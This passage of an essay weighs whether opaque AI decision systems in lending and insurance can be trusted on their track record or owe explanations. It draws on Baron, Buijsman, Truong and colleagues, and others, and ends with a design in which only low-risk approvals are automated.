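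Experiments can settle these factual disagreements for a particular workplace. A bank can measure how often its officers are right when the system gives explanations and when it doesn't. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system if it still produces better final decisions. He also acknowledges that the usual explanations, such as scores for each feature, have done little to improve people's decisions.

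### What counts as trust

Other disagreements are about the word "trust". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something extra, such as goodwill, but they disagree about what the extra part is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but trust only agents, although she allowed that some agents might be artificial.

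In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that explainability isn't necessary for the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI. In an interview on Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he explains that if you trust a friend to feed your cat out of goodwill, you need some idea of why she does it. But he thinks trusting current AI systems this way is a mistake, because they have no goodwill. We can instead trust them in a weaker sense, by using them without constantly questioning whether they work, and a long record of success can justify this.

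Baron imagines finding an alien device that recommends recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but it keeps suggesting meals you enjoy, so it seems reasonable to go on using it. This is convincing for recipes, because you can judge each one at dinner and a bad one does little harm. A lender can't judge its decisions so quickly, so it has a much weaker basis for relying on a system that nobody can explain.

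Ning Fan argues, against Baron, that opacity makes AI systems unsuitable for trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. People on either side could expect the same system to make the same number of errors. Good test results can justify trust if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to do its job. If trust requires goodwill, tests can't justify it, but neither can an explanation of a system that has no goodwill.

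### Explanations that take too long to find

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that we will sometimes have to trust AI systems without an explanation, even under ideal conditions. In their mathematical model, the explainer is honest and wants to help, and communication is perfect. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to connect it to a concept that the listener already knows, but doesn't know which concepts they share. So the explainer tries one after another. If the explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the average number of attempts is

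N / (K + 1)

Greater expertise can make explanation harder. An explainer with 300 concepts, ten of them shared, needs about 27 attempts, while one with 3,000 concepts and the same ten shared needs about 273.

Giving up can also be rational. Suppose they begin with no idea how much they share, and so treat every amount of overlap as equally likely. The first attempt has a one in two chance of success. If it fails, they have reason to think they share less than they hoped, and the second attempt has a one in three chance. If that fails too, the third has a one in four chance. If the effort of each attempt is equivalent to 30% of the value of a successful explanation, they should stop after two failures, even though a third attempt might have worked.

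The result is weaker than the title suggests. With unlimited time, the explainer would eventually reach a shared concept, so the result shows only that an explanation may not be worth the time it takes to find. The explainer in the model also searches blindly, while a good teacher starts with something the student probably knows. A bank, for example, can safely assume its customers know what a missed payment is. The argument is more plausible for a system that finds a pattern among thousands of measurements that no familiar concept describes.

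Truong and colleagues don't think trust fully replaces understanding, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily adapt it to a new situation or explain it to others. They also worry that language models will give superficially convincing explanations that lead people to stop asking for real ones. They recommend that developers build a separate track record for each kind of task, in a form others can verify.

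### Reasons for a correct decision

Some philosophers think the applicant is owed a reason even if the lender's system almost never makes a mistake and was right to refuse her. Buijsman describes Vredenburgh's view that people have a right to "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present their interests, plan around the rules that affect them, and hold others to account. Lazar argues that power over people must be legitimate as well as beneficial, and that legitimacy requires explanations. Whether people are owed explanations is a question about how institutions should treat them, so better test results can't settle it.

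The lender could tell her that its system is rarely wrong. This is a reason to accept its decisions in general, but the lender would tell every other applicant the same thing, and it gives her nothing to respond to. A faithful explanation and a justification would give her what *Justifiability and AI* calls motivating and normative reasons. Buijsman considers a more modest proposal, that organisations publish a system's goals, accuracy and known biases. He thinks this would help people object to the system as a whole, but not to a particular decision.

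He prefers to give the AI system a different job. In an example he takes from Zerilli and colleagues, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores, and staff regularly check a selection of these payments. An employee assesses all other claims without help from the AI. Everyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it, and nobody needs an explanation for a claim that was paid.

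A lender could do the same. Its model would approve the safest applications, for which a good track record may be justification enough, and an officer would decide the rest. The applicant could tell the officer about her hospital stay, and he would have to give his own reasons if he refused her. But the model would still determine who needs an officer's approval. If it wrongly sent most seasonal workers to an officer, they would wait longer and risk refusals that equally safe applicants avoided. The officer could explain why he refused one of them, but not why the model had sent him her application.
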